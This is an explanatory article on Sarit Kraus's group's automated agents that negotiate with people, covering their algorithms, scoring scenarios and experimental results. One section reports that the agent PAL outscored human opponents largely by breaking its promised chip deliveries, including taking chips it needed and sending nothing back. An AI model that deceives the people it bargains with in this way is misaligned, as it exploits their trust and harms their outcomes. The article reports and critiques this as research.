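# Sarit Kraus's automated agents that negotiate with people: QOAgent, KBAgent and Genius

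## Setting up a negotiation between a program and a person

Automated negotiation is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with programs that bargain over things like a price, a meeting time or the terms of a treaty. Most early research assumed an opponent that calculates perfectly, often another program. Sarit Kraus, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, won the 2007 Autonomous Agents Research Award, whose citation credits her with pioneering techniques for computational negotiation. She studied negotiation with human opponents, working with Raz Lin, also at Bar-Ilan, Ya'akov (Kobi) Gal of Ben-Gurion University and Jonathan Wilkenfeld of the University of Maryland's Department of Government and Politics. The group wanted programs that could bargain well with ordinary people, mainly so that people could practise against them or use them for advice.

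People have limited time, attention and ability to calculate, so they do not always choose the option that scores best for them. Researchers call this bounded rationality. The program also has incomplete information, because it knows its own utilities (the number of points each outcome is worth to it) but not exactly those of the person. In *Negotiating with bounded rational agents in environments with incomplete information*, Lin, Kraus and colleagues (2008) point out that a negotiator may learn the other side's preferences only during the talks. The two problems make each other worse, since an odd offer may reflect either unusual preferences or a mistake.

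### What counts as negotiating well

In their *Communications of the ACM* review article *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate With Humans?*, Lin and Kraus (2010) call a program proficient if it gets the best possible deal for itself. They acknowledge that an agent could also be judged by whether it raises the combined utility of both sides, whether most of its negotiations end in agreement, or whether the person can tell that the opponent is a program. Another possible standard is generality, meaning whether the same agent can negotiate about different subjects without being rebuilt. Lin and Kraus don't choose a best standard and doubt that one exists.

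The choice matters because an agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, AutONA was a program that haggled over price and quantity in a small market. The people who traded with it did not detect which negotiator was the software, but in the first experiments it earned less than they did.

The best possible deal is also hard to measure, because nobody knows what a given person would have accepted. The experiments therefore use a more modest standard, which is whether the agent scores higher than a person playing the same role.

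### Why equilibrium strategies do badly with people

Game theory's standard advice for bargaining is to play an equilibrium strategy, one that is best for a player provided the others also play theirs. Kraus, Hoz-Weiss and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving crises through automated bilateral negotiations*, tried this in a simulated fishing dispute modelled on the 1995 quarrel between Canada and Spain over turbot. The two sides had to agree on the season's total catch, between 1 and 54 tons, and on side matters such as trade sanctions and pollution. Each side knew the other's utilities exactly.

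Their agent reasoned backwards from the deadline. In the last period before it, a rational player accepts any deal at least as good as walking out or letting time expire. The player making the offer therefore proposes the deal it likes best among those both sides would accept. One period earlier, an offer must also be worth at least as much to each side as waiting for that later deal. Repeating this step back to the first period gives the agent an offer for every period. The calculation is easy, and two players who follow it reach an agreement.

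People did not follow it. In preliminary experiments they became frustrated with the agent, and the talks often ended with no agreement. Kraus (2016), in *Human-Agent Decision-making*, attributes this to the agent's inflexibility, because the deal it proposed and would accept did not change over time. People usually open by demanding more than they hope to get, which leaves them room to come down. Someone who bargains that way and keeps getting the same offer back will conclude that the other side is not negotiating.

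The team repaired the agent by hand so that it opened with a more demanding offer than it would settle for and could accept deals that fell short of its target by a set number of points. It also treated threatening messages as a warning that the person might walk out. With these changes, it scored significantly higher than people when playing Spain and about the same when playing Canada.

The evidence against equilibrium play in the group's later scenarios is more indirect. According to Kraus, the researchers computed an equilibrium for negotiations with incomplete information but never let people play against it. They compared its offers with the deals that pairs of people had reached and found that the offers gave the other side far less. From this they reasonably inferred that people would refuse them.

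Equilibrium agents do not always fail against people. In a three-player trading game in which two sellers competed for one customer, an equilibrium agent playing the customer beat people in the United States, Israel and China. Kraus suspects that the competition between the sellers led them to accept offers that people refuse in other settings. When the equilibrium agent played a seller, it did worse than people.

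Part of the trouble is that people care about more than their own points. They dislike unequal splits and return favours and slights. Lin and Kraus cite an experiment by Alan Sanfey with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People refused unfair offers from other people significantly more often than unfair offers from a computer, so the result can depend on whether people know that they face a program. Instead of full rationality, designers can make only the much weaker assumption that a person given two offers will prefer the one worth more points to him or her.

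### The rules of the negotiation

*GPNEG* (Lin, Kraus and Wilkenfeld, 2007) describes the software in which the group ran its negotiations. Before the start, each side receives a table showing how many points each possible term of the deal is worth to it. It also receives three such tables for the other side, one for each type. A type is one of a short list of possible utility functions known to both sides, and here the three types are short-term, long-term and compromising orientations. Neither side knows which type its opponent is.

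The talks last at most 14 periods of two minutes each. Either side can send as many messages as it likes within a period, unlike in the textbook model of bargaining, where players take turns making one offer at a time. A player builds an offer by choosing a value for each issue from a menu, and the software sends it as a sentence in plain English. An offer can cover some or all of the issues, and it binds both sides if accepted. Players can also send queries and promises, which look like offers but aren't binding even if accepted, and they can pick comments and threats from a prepared list. A player who rejects an offer can explain why in free text.

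Partial agreements let people settle one issue at a time. The parties may later improve on what they agreed, but neither can take back its consent except by opting out, which ends the whole negotiation early with a fixed outcome for both sides. Otherwise the talks end with a full agreement or at the deadline. If the parties have only a partial agreement at the deadline, it takes effect and each open issue gets its "no agreement" value. If they have agreed on nothing, both get the status quo outcome.

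Utilities are additive, which means that one adds up the points for each item in the agreement. Every issue has a weight and every possible value has a score. Each player also has a time cost, a number of points gained or lost with each period that passes. For an agreement in period *t*:

utility = (weight × score, summed over all issues) + (time cost × *t*)

### The two test scenarios

In the first scenario England and Zimbabwe meet at a 14-week summit, one week per period, to give substance to the World Health Organization's convention on tobacco control. They negotiate over:

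- the size of a Global Tobacco Fund for countries that want to end their economic dependence on tobacco: $10 billion, $50 billion, $100 billion or no agreement;
- the effect on other aid to Zimbabwe: no cut, a cut of half the fund's size, a cut equal to the fund, or no agreement;
- Zimbabwe's tariffs on imports: lower, higher or no agreement;
- England's imports: more, fewer or no agreement;
- other long-term health issues: a similar fund, a committee to discuss creating one, a committee to draw up an agenda for later talks, or no agreement.

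Multiplying the options (4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4) gives 576 possible agreements. The two countries want opposite things on the first two issues, but both may like some of the options on trade and the other health issues. If the summit fails, England loses political capital but saves money for now, whereas Zimbabwe faces financial hardship. If England opts out, it imposes trade sanctions on Zimbabwe; if Zimbabwe opts out, it boycotts British goods.

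The second scenario begins after a successful job interview, when an employer and a candidate have to settle the terms of hiring:

- a monthly salary of $7,000, $12,000 or $20,000;
- a post as quality tester, programmer, team manager or project manager;
- a leased car, no car or no agreement;
- a pension contribution of 0, 10 or 20 percent of salary, or no agreement;
- a fast promotion track (two years), a slow one (four years) or no agreement;
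- a working day of 8, 9 or 10 hours.

That makes 1,296 possible agreements. If the two sides reach no agreement by the deadline, the employer hires the candidate on a standard contract that neither can renegotiate for a year. An employer who opts out has to postpone the project and may have to cancel it. A candidate who opts out will struggle to find other work, because the employer will speak badly of them to the heads of other large companies.

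| Role | Lowest and highest utility | Status quo at the start | Change per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | −575 to 895 | 150 | +12 |
| Zimbabwe | −680 to 830 | −610 | −16 |
| Employer | 170 to 620 | 240 | −6 |
| Job candidate | 60 to 635 | 160 | −8 |

The figures are for the short-term types. Lin and colleagues (2007) printed the candidate's status quo score as −160, but the minus sign looks like a misprint. The full score tables give +160, and a positive score makes more sense because the candidate still gets a job on standard terms. The tables, which can be used to calculate the value of any deal, are in an appendix to *Training with Automated Agents Improves People's Behavior in Negotiation and Coordination Tasks* (Lin, Gal and colleagues, 2012).

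Suppose two short-term negotiators reach a middling compromise on tobacco: a $50 billion fund, other aid cut by half that amount, lower Zimbabwean tariffs, more English imports, and a committee to discuss a further health fund. England gets 100 + 120 + 15 − 20 + 20 = 235 points, and Zimbabwe gets 100 + 0 − 30 + 35 + 30 = 135. If they reach the deadline without a deal, the status quo gives England 150 points and Zimbabwe −610, so the compromise is worth 85 points more than failure to England and 745 more to Zimbabwe. Delay also favors England, since the same deal signed ten periods later gives it 355 points and Zimbabwe −25. Zimbabwe's one source of leverage is opting out, which leaves it with −530 points, slightly better than the status quo, and England with −105.

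The stronger side is less clear in the job scenario. Lin and colleagues thought it was the candidate, because the candidate gets hired whatever happens, though they called this more of a psychological interpretation. If anything, the scoring favors the employer, because the candidate loses more points per period and has a lower status quo score.

This scenario is better at showing how both sides can gain from a trade. With a leased car instead of no car, a short-term candidate gains 200 points and a short-term employer loses only 50. With a ten-hour day instead of an eight-hour one, the candidate loses 120 points and the employer gains 150. If the two are close to agreeing on eight hours and no car, switching to ten hours and a car gives the candidate 80 more points and the employer 100 more.

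But a negotiator has to know the other side's type to find such trades, and a wrong guess can lower its score. A second fund for other health issues takes 80 points from a short-term England but gives a long-term England 350, so Zimbabwe would be foolish to make a concession elsewhere to get the fund from a long-term England.

### Agents that people had already played against

Lin and Kraus reviewed seven agents or families of agents, all of them tested with people. They left out agents that had met only other programs, on the ground that such tests cannot show how an agent fares with humans. (The rule makes testing slow and costly, a problem that the group later tried to ease with agents written by students.)

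The oldest of the seven was Diplomat, which Kraus and Daniel Lehmann had built more than twenty years earlier to play the board game Diplomacy. Players in that game negotiate with several rivals at once and may lie and break their promises. Diplomat had five modules with adjustable personality traits, so its character could change from game to game. It estimated its rivals' traits, such as their attitude to risk, to judge whether they would keep their promises, and it decided partly at random whether to keep its own. It played well, and most of the people in its games could not tell which player was the program. But games of Diplomacy take so long that the team played too few for statistically significant results, and the agent could only play Diplomacy.

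Lin and Kraus looked for a feature that all seven agents shared and that might explain their success. They found none, but a few design choices recurred. Diplomat and the group's own QOAgent, built for the tobacco and job scenarios, both used randomness, which makes an agent harder to manipulate. AutONA conceded gradually, as did an agent by Catholijn Jonker and colleagues that guessed a buyer's or seller's preferences from past offers. Concessions may put people at ease and prompt them to concede in turn, but an agent can concede too much. People who bargained as buyers against Jonker's agent did somewhat better than the agent had done as a buyer against a copy of itself, apparently because they got it to concede more than they did.

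Several agents also drew on databases of earlier play. Ron Katz and Kraus built one that played the ultimatum game against a new person each time. When someone accepted an offer, the agent assumed that any more generous offer would also have been accepted, and when someone refused, it assumed that any less generous offer would also have been refused. This let it learn a lot from few games, and it earned more on average than people did. Gal and others worked with Colored Trails, a board game in which players trade coloured chips to reach a goal square. They used records of human play to predict how a person would respond to each possible trade, and their agent outscored both people and equilibrium players. KBAgent, QOAgent's successor, later used a similar database in the tobacco and job scenarios.

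These results are hard to compare because the agents played different games and their designers measured different things. For example, soldiers practise negotiating with animated characters called virtual humans, and in one exercise they try to persuade a doctor to move his clinic out of a war zone. The designers reported that trainees enjoyed the system and learned from their mistakes, but did not report how well the characters bargained. None of the seven agents played an equilibrium strategy, most likely, Lin and Kraus thought, because such strategies had already done so poorly with people.

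## How QOAgent chooses and accepts offers, and how it did against people

QOAgent is named after the "qualitative offer", the rule it uses to choose its proposals. During the talks it keeps updating its guess about the person's type, works out the best offer to make to someone of that type, and compares the person's proposals with that offer. Lin and colleagues describe the method mostly in words, but *Negociating with bounded rational agents in environments with incomplete information*, Bonardi's slide presentation on the group's 2008 paper, gives the formulas.

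### Guessing the other side's type

The agent starts by treating every type as equally likely. After each offer from the person, and after each reply to one of its own offers, it revises the probabilities with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

new probability of a type = (old probability × likelihood of the offer from that type) ÷ (the same product, summed over all types)

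The likelihood is the chance that a person of that type would make this particular offer. Nobody knows that chance, so the agent uses the Luce number, which is the offer's utility divided by the sum of the utilities of all possible offers. This amounts to assuming that people are twice as likely to propose a deal worth 200 points to them as one worth 100. It is a loose assumption, but it allows for people who make odd offers or mistakes. (Many scores in the tobacco scenario are negative, so they need rescaling before the division makes sense.)

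For example, a negotiation might have four possible deals, A, B, C and D, worth 10, 8, 5 and 1 points to the agent. The person could be one of two types. The deals are worth 1, 5, 8 and 10 points to the first type, and 8, 10, 5 and 1 to the second. The person opens by proposing C. The Luce number of C is 8/24 for the first type and 5/24 for the second, so the probability of the first type rises from 50 to about 62 percent. The first type becomes the believed type, and the agent acts as if it were certain of this until another type becomes more probable.

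In the group's own scenarios, the agent can learn much less than this from a single offer. Suppose a short-term employer opens with a salary of $7,000, a programmer's post, no car, a 10 percent pension contribution, slow promotion and a ten-hour day. No deal is worth more to that employer. Yet under the score tables that Lin and colleagues published in 2012, and ignoring time costs, the rule changes the probabilities of the three types from one third each to about 33 percent for short-term, 35 for long-term and 32 for compromising. The agent would now treat the short-term employer as a long-term one, because the offer is very good for all three types and stands out slightly more from the average deal for the long-term type. Later offers may correct the mistake. But the agent bases its next proposal only on the leading type, so a lead of two percentage points has the same effect as a lead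 of ninety.

### Choosing an offer

The textbook way to choose an offer is to multiply its utility by the probability that the other side will accept it, and to propose whichever offer has the highest product. QOAgent has no reliable figure for that probability. Its designers turned instead to qualitative decision theory, which relies on the order of the options and on worst cases. For every possible offer, the agent calculates two values:

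agent's value = agent's rank × agent's Luce number

other side's value = other side's rank × (agent's Luce number + other side's Luce number)

An offer's rank is its place in the order from worst to best, divided by the number of offers. For the other side, the agent uses the rank and Luce number of the type it believes it is facing. It takes the smaller of the two values for each offer and proposes the offer where that value is highest. This rests on what Lin and colleagues call a pessimistic assumption, that the chance of a deal depends on whichever side likes it less.

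If the agent takes the person to be of the first type, the four deals come out like this:

| Deal | Points for agent | Points for person | Agent's value | Other side's value | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.417 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.250 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 0.104 | 0.406 | 0.104 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.458 | 0.010 |

The agent proposes B. It would like A better, but the person ranks A last, which pulls the smaller value down.

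The two values are calculated differently, in a way that helps the agent. The second uses the sum of both sides' Luce numbers, which Bonardi reads as a rough measure of joint welfare. If it used only the other side's Luce number, B and C would tie at 0.104 because the two deals mirror each other. Adding the agent's Luce number breaks the tie in favor of B, which gives the agent more.

The proposal also depends heavily on which type the agent believes the person is. If it believed the person was the second type, it would propose A, which is worth 8 points to that type. A person who was actually the first type would get 1 point from A and would probably take the offer as an insult.

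The rule does not depend on the agent's earlier offers, so its offer should change little while it believes its opponent is the same type, apart from small shifts that time costs may cause. The equilibrium agent in the fishing dispute also repeated one offer, which frustrated the people who faced it. QOAgent is more flexible than that agent mainly in what it will accept.

### Deciding whether to accept

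When the person makes an offer, the agent first works out what it would propose next. It then goes through three steps:

1. If the person's offer is worth at least as much to the agent as its own next proposal, it accepts.
2. If not, it compares what the two offers are worth to the person, going by the believed type. When they differ by no more than a threshold *T*, the person should hardly mind which of them goes through, so the agent rejects the offer and makes its own proposal.
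3. If they differ by more than *T*, the person will probably refuse the agent's proposal. The agent then accepts the person's offer with a probability equal to that offer's rank in its own order, and otherwise goes ahead with its counter-offer.

In the example, the person has proposed C, which gives the agent 5 points. The agent's next proposal is B, which would give it 8, so it does not accept C at the first step. For the person, C is worth 8 points and B is worth 5, a difference of 3. If *T* is 1, the agent goes to the third step and accepts C with a probability of 0.5, because C ranks second from the bottom of its four deals. If *T* were 3 or more, the agent would reject C and propose B.

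Bonardi's version adds a reservation price, a minimum utility below which the agent is unwilling to accept an offer. It also has the agent *reject* with a probability equal to the rank. That would make the agent more likely to refuse good offers than bad ones, so it is almost certainly a mistake, and Lin and colleagues' version must be right.

The third step lets QOAgent settle for less than it was about to ask for, which an equilibrium agent would never do. It also rewards persistence, because if the agent makes a fresh random draw each time, someone who proposes C three times in a row has a seven in eight chance of getting it. A stubborn person could exploit this randomness, although Lin and Kraus thought randomness made agents harder to manipulate. Only a reservation price would limit the agent's losses.

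### The experiment

Lin and colleagues tested QOAgent with computer science undergraduates at Bar-Ilan, running 44 simulations in each of the two scenarios. In each simulation, a student negotiated once with another student and once with the agent. Half of the students negotiated with the agent first. The researchers didn't tell them in advance which opponent they were facing, and instructed them to use the score tables to get the best agreement they could for themselves.

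This design gives 22 negotiations between people in each scenario, and 22 with the agent in each role. The published statistics fit these counts, because the printed averages and standard deviations reproduce the reported test results exactly when each average covers 22 negotiations.

| QOAgent's role | QOAgent's average | People in that role, against people | QOAgent's opponents | People in the opponents' role, against people |
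|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 565.1 | 331.8 | −322.55 | −92.6 |
| Zimbabwe | 18.45 | −92.6 | 311.5 | 331.8 |
| Job candidate | 409.0 | 309.7 | 448.82 | 410.6 |
| Employer | 437.3 | 410.6 | 342.45 | 309.7 |

QOAgent scored higher on average than people in all four roles, but the difference was statistically significant only for England and the job candidate. The abstract of *Negotiating with bounded rational agents in environments with incomplete information* therefore overstates the result in claiming significantly better agreements "in most of the cases".

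The other two results don't show that the agent was only as good as people, either. As Zimbabwe, it scored 111 points more on average, but individual scores varied so much that the data would fit a true advantage of anything from slightly below zero to about 250 points. Lin and colleagues attribute the higher average to the agent's readiness to accept offers, since Zimbabwe loses points as time passes. In the employer role, the gap was only 27 points.

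Negotiations with the agent also ended in full agreement more often than those between people. In the tobacco scenario the figures were a little over 72 percent with the agent and 64 percent between people, and in the job scenario 86 and 72 percent. These percentages correspond to 32 of 44 negotiations against 14 of 22, and 38 of 44 against 16 of 22. Lin and colleagues report both differences as highly significant (p < 0.006), but with so few negotiations, gaps this size could easily arise by chance. The test also separated partial agreements from no agreement, which may explain the significance. These results are weak evidence that the agent makes full agreements more likely.

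### Did the other side gain too?

Lin and Kraus say in *Automated Negotiations*, the preprint of their review article, that the two sides' combined utility was higher when QOAgent took part. The average total was higher in all four roles, but in one case the person did far worse.

When the agent played England, it scored 233 points more than people had in that role, while the people playing Zimbabwe scored 230 points less than they had against other people. The combined total rose only from 239.2 to 242.5, so the agent's gain came mostly from Zimbabwe's loss. The same kind of test that the researchers used for the agent's gain shows the people's loss about as clearly. Lin and colleagues report a significant joint improvement in the sum of the two sides' ranks, which rose from 1.17 to 1.25, rather than in points.

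A later experiment points the same way. In the 2012 study, 15 people with no previous practice played Zimbabwe against QOAgent and averaged −320, almost exactly the earlier figure. (QOAgent's own scores came out differently in an experiment that the group published in 2010.)

The job scenario supports the claim better. With the agent as candidate, the combined total rose from 720.3 to 852.8, and employers averaged 38 points more than they had against human candidates. The rise in the total is significant, although the printed p-value of 0.002 should probably be 0.02, judging by the test statistic beside it. The employers' gain is small enough to be chance, but the agent's extra 99 points don't seem to have lowered the employers' scores.

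The score tables help explain the contrast. When England and Zimbabwe both have short-term orientations, the two issues on which they want opposite outcomes make up 80 percent of the weight, so England's gains from tougher bargaining come mostly at Zimbabwe's expense. The job scenario leaves more room for trades, such as a car in exchange for longer hours, and a negotiator that adds up the points correctly is more likely to find them.

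### Why the agent gained mainly in one role

Lin and colleagues noticed that the significant gains came in only one role per scenario, as they had for the agent in the fishing dispute. They suggest that England and the candidate are the dominant sides, and that the agent used that strength better than people did. This explanation is convincing for England, because delay works in its favor and the agent gives more weight to the passing of time than people do.

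The argument that the candidate has less to lose is weaker, because the scoring, if anything, favors the employer. The misprinted status quo of −160 would weaken it further, since every possible agreement would then score higher than the candidate's fallback. The students may have felt secure because they would get the job either way, but nobody measured this.

A simpler explanation for the job scenario is that the agent had more room to improve on people as the candidate than as the employer. When people negotiated with each other, the outcomes had an average rank of 0.75 for the employer and 0.56 for the candidate. The agent reached 0.77 as the employer and 0.75 as the candidate. The same explanation doesn't fit the tobacco scenario, where people did about equally well in both roles (0.58 as England and 0.60 as Zimbabwe), so the two scenarios may need different explanations.

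In the negotiation logs, Lin and colleagues found that people seemed to judge an offer more by its content than by its points, especially in the job scenario, where students could more easily imagine themselves. Someone who cares about being a project manager may give up too many points for the title. If so, part of the agent's advantage came from the scoring system, because the agent followed the points table exactly, while students also acted on preferences that the table left out, and these choices were scored as mistakes.

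### Where QOAgent falls short

Most agreements came from people's offers, according to Bonardi, who lists better offer generation as future work. QOAgent makes only one offer per period, although the protocol allows several. Its scores are therefore better evidence for its acceptance rule than for the more elaborate rule that picks its proposals. The scores also depend on people proposing deals until one is good enough for QOAgent to accept.

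The offer rule has to score every possible agreement. That is easy with 576 or 1,296 agreements, but ten issues with five options each would give almost ten million. Lin and Kraus acknowledge that the agent scales badly when there are many possible offers, and that its performance can suffer as a result.

Lin and Kraus also write that nobody had shown whether QOAgent could keep up its high scores against other programs. This seems to conflict with Bonardi's account of the 2008 paper, which describes two such tests. In one, QOAgent played against a copy of itself, and both the average and the combined utilities were higher than in the experiments with people. In the other, it played against an agent that used a Bayesian equilibrium, an equilibrium for players unsure of each other's type. QOAgent again scored higher than in negotiations involving people, and the talks ended early. The two accounts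 are compatible if Lin and Kraus meant the varied programs, written by other designers, that an agent would meet in an open market, because a copy of itself and a textbook equilibrium player are a poor sample of those.

The sample was also narrow, since all the participants were computer science students at one university. Bonardi suggests repeating the experiment with real negotiators.

QOAgent's most basic limit is that it can only choose among types, which are utility functions that someone has written for it beforehand. If a person's real preferences lie between two types, or are unlike any of them, the agent still picks the closest match and plans its offers around it. This problem could hardly arise in the experiments, because the researchers gave each student one of the listed score tables, but nobody supplies such a list outside the laboratory.

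## How KBAgent predicts people from earlier negotiations

QOAgent predicts what a person is likely to propose using the Luce number, a formula that its designers assumed. Oshrat, Lin and Kraus (2009), in *Facing the Challenge of Human-Agent Negotiations via Effective General Opponent Modeling*, replaced the formula with records of what people had done. Their KBAgent (for "knowledge base") negotiates with each person only once, which is too short to learn much about them, so it learns from earlier negotiations by other people in the same scenario.

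### From old records to probabilities

KBAgent does most of its prediction work before a negotiation begins. It groups records of earlier negotiations by the type of person negotiating, such as short-term employers. For each group, it ranks the possible offers by their value to a person of that type. It then estimates how likely such a person is to propose each offer at each turn.

Simply counting past offers would not work. The job scenario has 1,296 possible agreements, so a modest database leaves nearly all of them with a count of zero, including many that a person might well propose. KBAgent uses kernel density estimation instead, which turns a small sample into a smooth probability curve without assuming the curve's shape. It places a small bump over every recorded offer and averages the bumps:

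density at *x* = average over the recorded offers of *K*((*x* − recorded offer) ÷ *h*) ÷ *h*

Here *K* is the shape of the bump, often the bell curve, and *h* is its width. Suppose five people opened with offers worth 500, 480, 480, 400 and 360 points to themselves. Nobody proposed an offer worth 440, so a plain count gives it a probability of zero. With bell-shaped bumps and a width of 40 points, it is about three quarters as likely as an offer worth 480, while an offer worth 200 still has a probability close to zero. Very narrow bumps give nearly the same result as the plain count, and very wide ones make every offer look about equally likely.

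Offers have neighbors only because they are sorted by utility, so the curve treats two offers worth the same number of points as nearly interchangeable, even if their terms are quite different. In the QOAgent experiments, people seemed to look more at an offer's content than at its points, so this smoothing probably blurs some real preferences.

Finally, KBAgent takes from the records the average utility that people of each type ended up with, which roughly indicates where the talks usually finish. Kraus lists qualitative decision-making and randomness among the features of both KBAgent and its predecessor, QOAgent.

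### What will a person accept?

Knowing what people propose doesn't tell an agent what they will accept. Peled, Gal and Kraus (2013), in *An Agent Design for Repeated Negotiation and Information Revelation with People*, describe how KBAgent gets from one to the other: it assumes that people will accept offers from a computer that are similar to the offers they make to each other. The estimate is then a simple fraction:

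chance of acceptance = acceptable offers worth no more than this one ÷ all acceptable offers

In an example from Oshrat, Lin and Kraus, the acceptable offers are worth 400, 380, 300, 280 and 200 points to the person. The estimated chance that the person accepts an offer worth 290 is 2/5, because two of the five offers, 280 and 200, are worth less, and someone who would take those should also take 290.

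One problem with this method is that it counts people's opening demands as acceptable offers. This criticism rests on reasoning, and nobody has reported it as a finding. A person who asks for 400 points would accept 400, but that tells us almost nothing about whether they would settle for 290. Suppose all five offers came from one negotiator who started at 400 and came down to 200. That person would clearly have taken 290 by the end, yet the estimate is still 40 percent. That estimate would be about right if the offers were the final offers of five different people.

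So the method probably underestimates people's willingness to settle, and an agent that relies on it may concede more than it has to. Using only each person's lowest offer would remove much of the bias, but it would also make the agent too optimistic early on, when someone who will eventually take 200 is still hoping for 400 and may well refuse 290.

The assumption that people treat computers like people could also matter. If people are as forgiving of computers in longer negotiations as they were in Sanfey's ultimatum game, records of people bargaining with each other would again make KBAgent too cautious, at least with opponents who know they face a program.

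Despite this, KBAgent did better against people than QOAgent had. Kraus reports that in the tobacco and job scenarios, KBAgent had a significant advantage over people in both roles, while QOAgent had a significant advantage in only one role per scenario. This fits the idea that observed behavior is a better guide than an assumed formula, but it doesn't prove it, because comparing two complete agents can't show which of their differences mattered. The method also needs new records for each scenario, because its probabilities are specific to that scenario's offers and score tables. KBAgent's algorithms later became part of NegoChat, an agent that negotiates by chat.

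### Partners who may break their word

In the tobacco and job scenarios, an accepted offer is binding, but real negotiators can break an agreement, and how often they do so may vary from place to place. Gal, Kraus and colleagues (2011), in *An Adaptive Agent for Negotiating with People in Different Cultures*, studied this with a version of the chip-trading game Colored Trails. Each player starts with 24 chips, eight steps from the goal, and every step uses a chip of the right color. Reaching the goal earns 100 points and each leftover chip earns 5, while a player who falls short loses 10 points for every remaining square. After agreeing on a trade, both players simultaneously choose which chips to send, and they can send all, some or none of what they promised.

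The researchers had no records of how people in different countries play this game, so they wrote the rules for their agent, PURB, by hand. PURB tracks its partner's helpfulness, which is the share of the partner's proposals that offer more chips than they ask for, and reliability, which is the share of promised chips that the partner sends. PURB always keeps its first agreement. After that, it sends all the chips it promised to a partner with high reliability and none to one with low reliability. For partners in between, its choice depends on whether each player still needs the other's chips. PURB also gives more weight to the partner's score when the partner cooperates.

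In games with 209 students, PURB beat its opponents in the United States by 170 points to 146 and lost to those in Lebanon by 159 to 180. The Lebanese students delivered 92 percent of the value they had promised, and PURB responded by delivering 98 percent and making generous offers. The American students delivered 65 percent and PURB delivered 62. PURB adapted without being told which country it was in. But because it had only three levels of reliability, it treated the Lebanese students as more dependable than they were. The students received a flat fee, so it is hard to know how much they cared about the points.

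In *Learning Human Negotiation Behavior Across Cultures*, Haim, Gal and colleagues then used these games to train standard classifiers to predict whether a person would accept a proposal. The classifiers were right 75 percent of the time for Lebanon, 74 percent for the United States and 70 percent for Israel. A single model for Lebanon and the United States together was right only 66 percent of the time, which the researchers took as a reason to model each country separately.

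American participants accepted about 75 percent of proposals, so a program that always predicted "accept" would have done about as well as the American model. Lebanese participants accepted only 39 percent. Always guessing the more common answer in each country would have been right about 70 percent of the time across the two countries, only slightly below the 74 percent for the separate models. Most of the separate models' advantage over the pooled one may therefore come just from how often people in each country accept proposals.

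In *A Cultural Sensitive Agent for Human-Computer Negotiation* (2012), Haim, Gal and colleagues built such predictions into a new agent called PAL. They trained neural networks on 222 games against PURB and 112 games between people in the United States and Israel. The data showed little about how Lebanese players react to broken promises, because the Lebanese players had kept their own promises so consistently. The team therefore added 64 games in Lebanon against a deliberately unreliable version of PURB.

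PAL uses the networks to plan two rounds ahead. For each proposal it considers, it predicts whether the person will accept and how many chips the person will then send, and it works out how many of its own chips to hand over. It estimates its final score from the position at the end of the two rounds and picks at random among proposals within 10 points of the best. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes that it will make the proposal in both rounds, so it does not have to predict what the person will propose. This assumption holds in only about half of the games.

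PAL played 157 new students and scored higher than its opponents in all three countries:

| Country | PURB | PURB's opponents | PAL | PAL's opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | 159 | 180 | 133 | 95 |
| United States | 170 | 146 | 193 | 76 |
| Israel | not in this study | not in this study | 153 | 98 |

PAL won largely by breaking promises. In the United States, it delivered 19 percent of what it had promised, while its opponents delivered 60 percent. In Lebanon, the figures were 39 and 69 percent. PAL kept its word more often in games that lasted many rounds. It was much less likely to deliver when the chips would let the other player reach the goal, or when it no longer needed its partner's help to reach the goal itself. In one Lebanese game, PAL agreed to trade two chips for two and sent both. Under the next agreement, the person sent PAL the chips it needed to finish, but PAL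 sent nothing in return.

Haim and colleagues conclude that PAL outperforms people, which is true in the sense that it outscored its opponents. But the test for QOAgent was whether the agent scored more than a person would have in its place. In Lebanon, PAL scored 26 points less than PURB had in the same game, and it outscored its opponents only because they scored 85 points less than PURB's opponents had. PAL did worse than PURB in the games where it needed the other player's help. It averaged 107 points compared with PURB's 160 when neither player could reach the goal alone, and 79 compared with 120 when only the agent needed help. When it didn't need help, it did slightly better than PURB (212 compared with 198). The two agents played different students, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but PURB, the older and more honest program, would have been the better choice in Lebanon for maximizing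 the agent's own score.

In the United States, breaking promises did lead to better results, at least in a single game with a stranger. Nobody tested what happens when people play PAL a second time.

### Deciding what to reveal

The players in those games could see each other's chips, but in the game that Peled and colleagues designed, the chips are hidden. Each round starts with both players revealing whichever chips they choose. They can offer only chips that they have revealed, although they can ask for anything. Players therefore have to reveal chips to trade, but doing so helps the other side judge how much to ask for. Agreements are binding again, there are at most five rounds, and the bonus for reaching the goal is 60 points.

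The agent MERN predicts what people will reveal, propose and accept. Its predictions were right 72, 68 and 71 percent of the time, respectively. Like PAL, it searches a short way ahead and then estimates its final score. Its training data included 39 games that people played against a scripted agent, so that MERN could learn how people react to moves that people rarely make.

MERN averaged 102 points in 24 games with people recruited online. People who took the agent's role against other people averaged 64. MERN reached the goal in 96 percent of its games, compared with 60 percent for people. MERN's opponents also did better than people facing a human, averaging 86 points. Peled and colleagues call that gain significant, but the published figures support this only with a one-sided t-test. The evidence is much stronger for the rise in the combined score, from 127 to 188.

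MERN takes more for itself and still leaves its opponent better off because it finds many points for both sides that people miss. It bargains hard for four rounds and becomes generous in the fifth. In one first-round proposal, it asked for eight chips in return for five, which would have given it 115 points and the person 25. In a last-round proposal, it asked for one chip and offered four, a trade worth 80 points to itself and 125 to the person. People accepted only 19 percent of its proposals, compared with 36 percent of those from other people. But 78 percent of MERN's proposals were Pareto optimal, compared with only 17 percent of people's, meaning that no other trade would have made one player better off without hurting the other.

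The agent also revealed its chips gradually, which Peled and colleagues consider a key part of its strategy. They did not test a version that revealed them all at once, so how much of the gain came from the timing is unknown.

The researchers tested whether old records are useful in a new game. When they cut the game from five rounds to two, MERN's average dropped to 64 points, still well above the 33 that people got. After they split the five-round records into two-round pieces and retrained the agent on them, its average rose to 84. This is encouraging for anyone building an agent like KBAgent, since collecting the records is the expensive part. However, the change to the rules was small, so the result is little evidence that records would carry over from, say, tobacco to job contracts.

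### Agents that model people now

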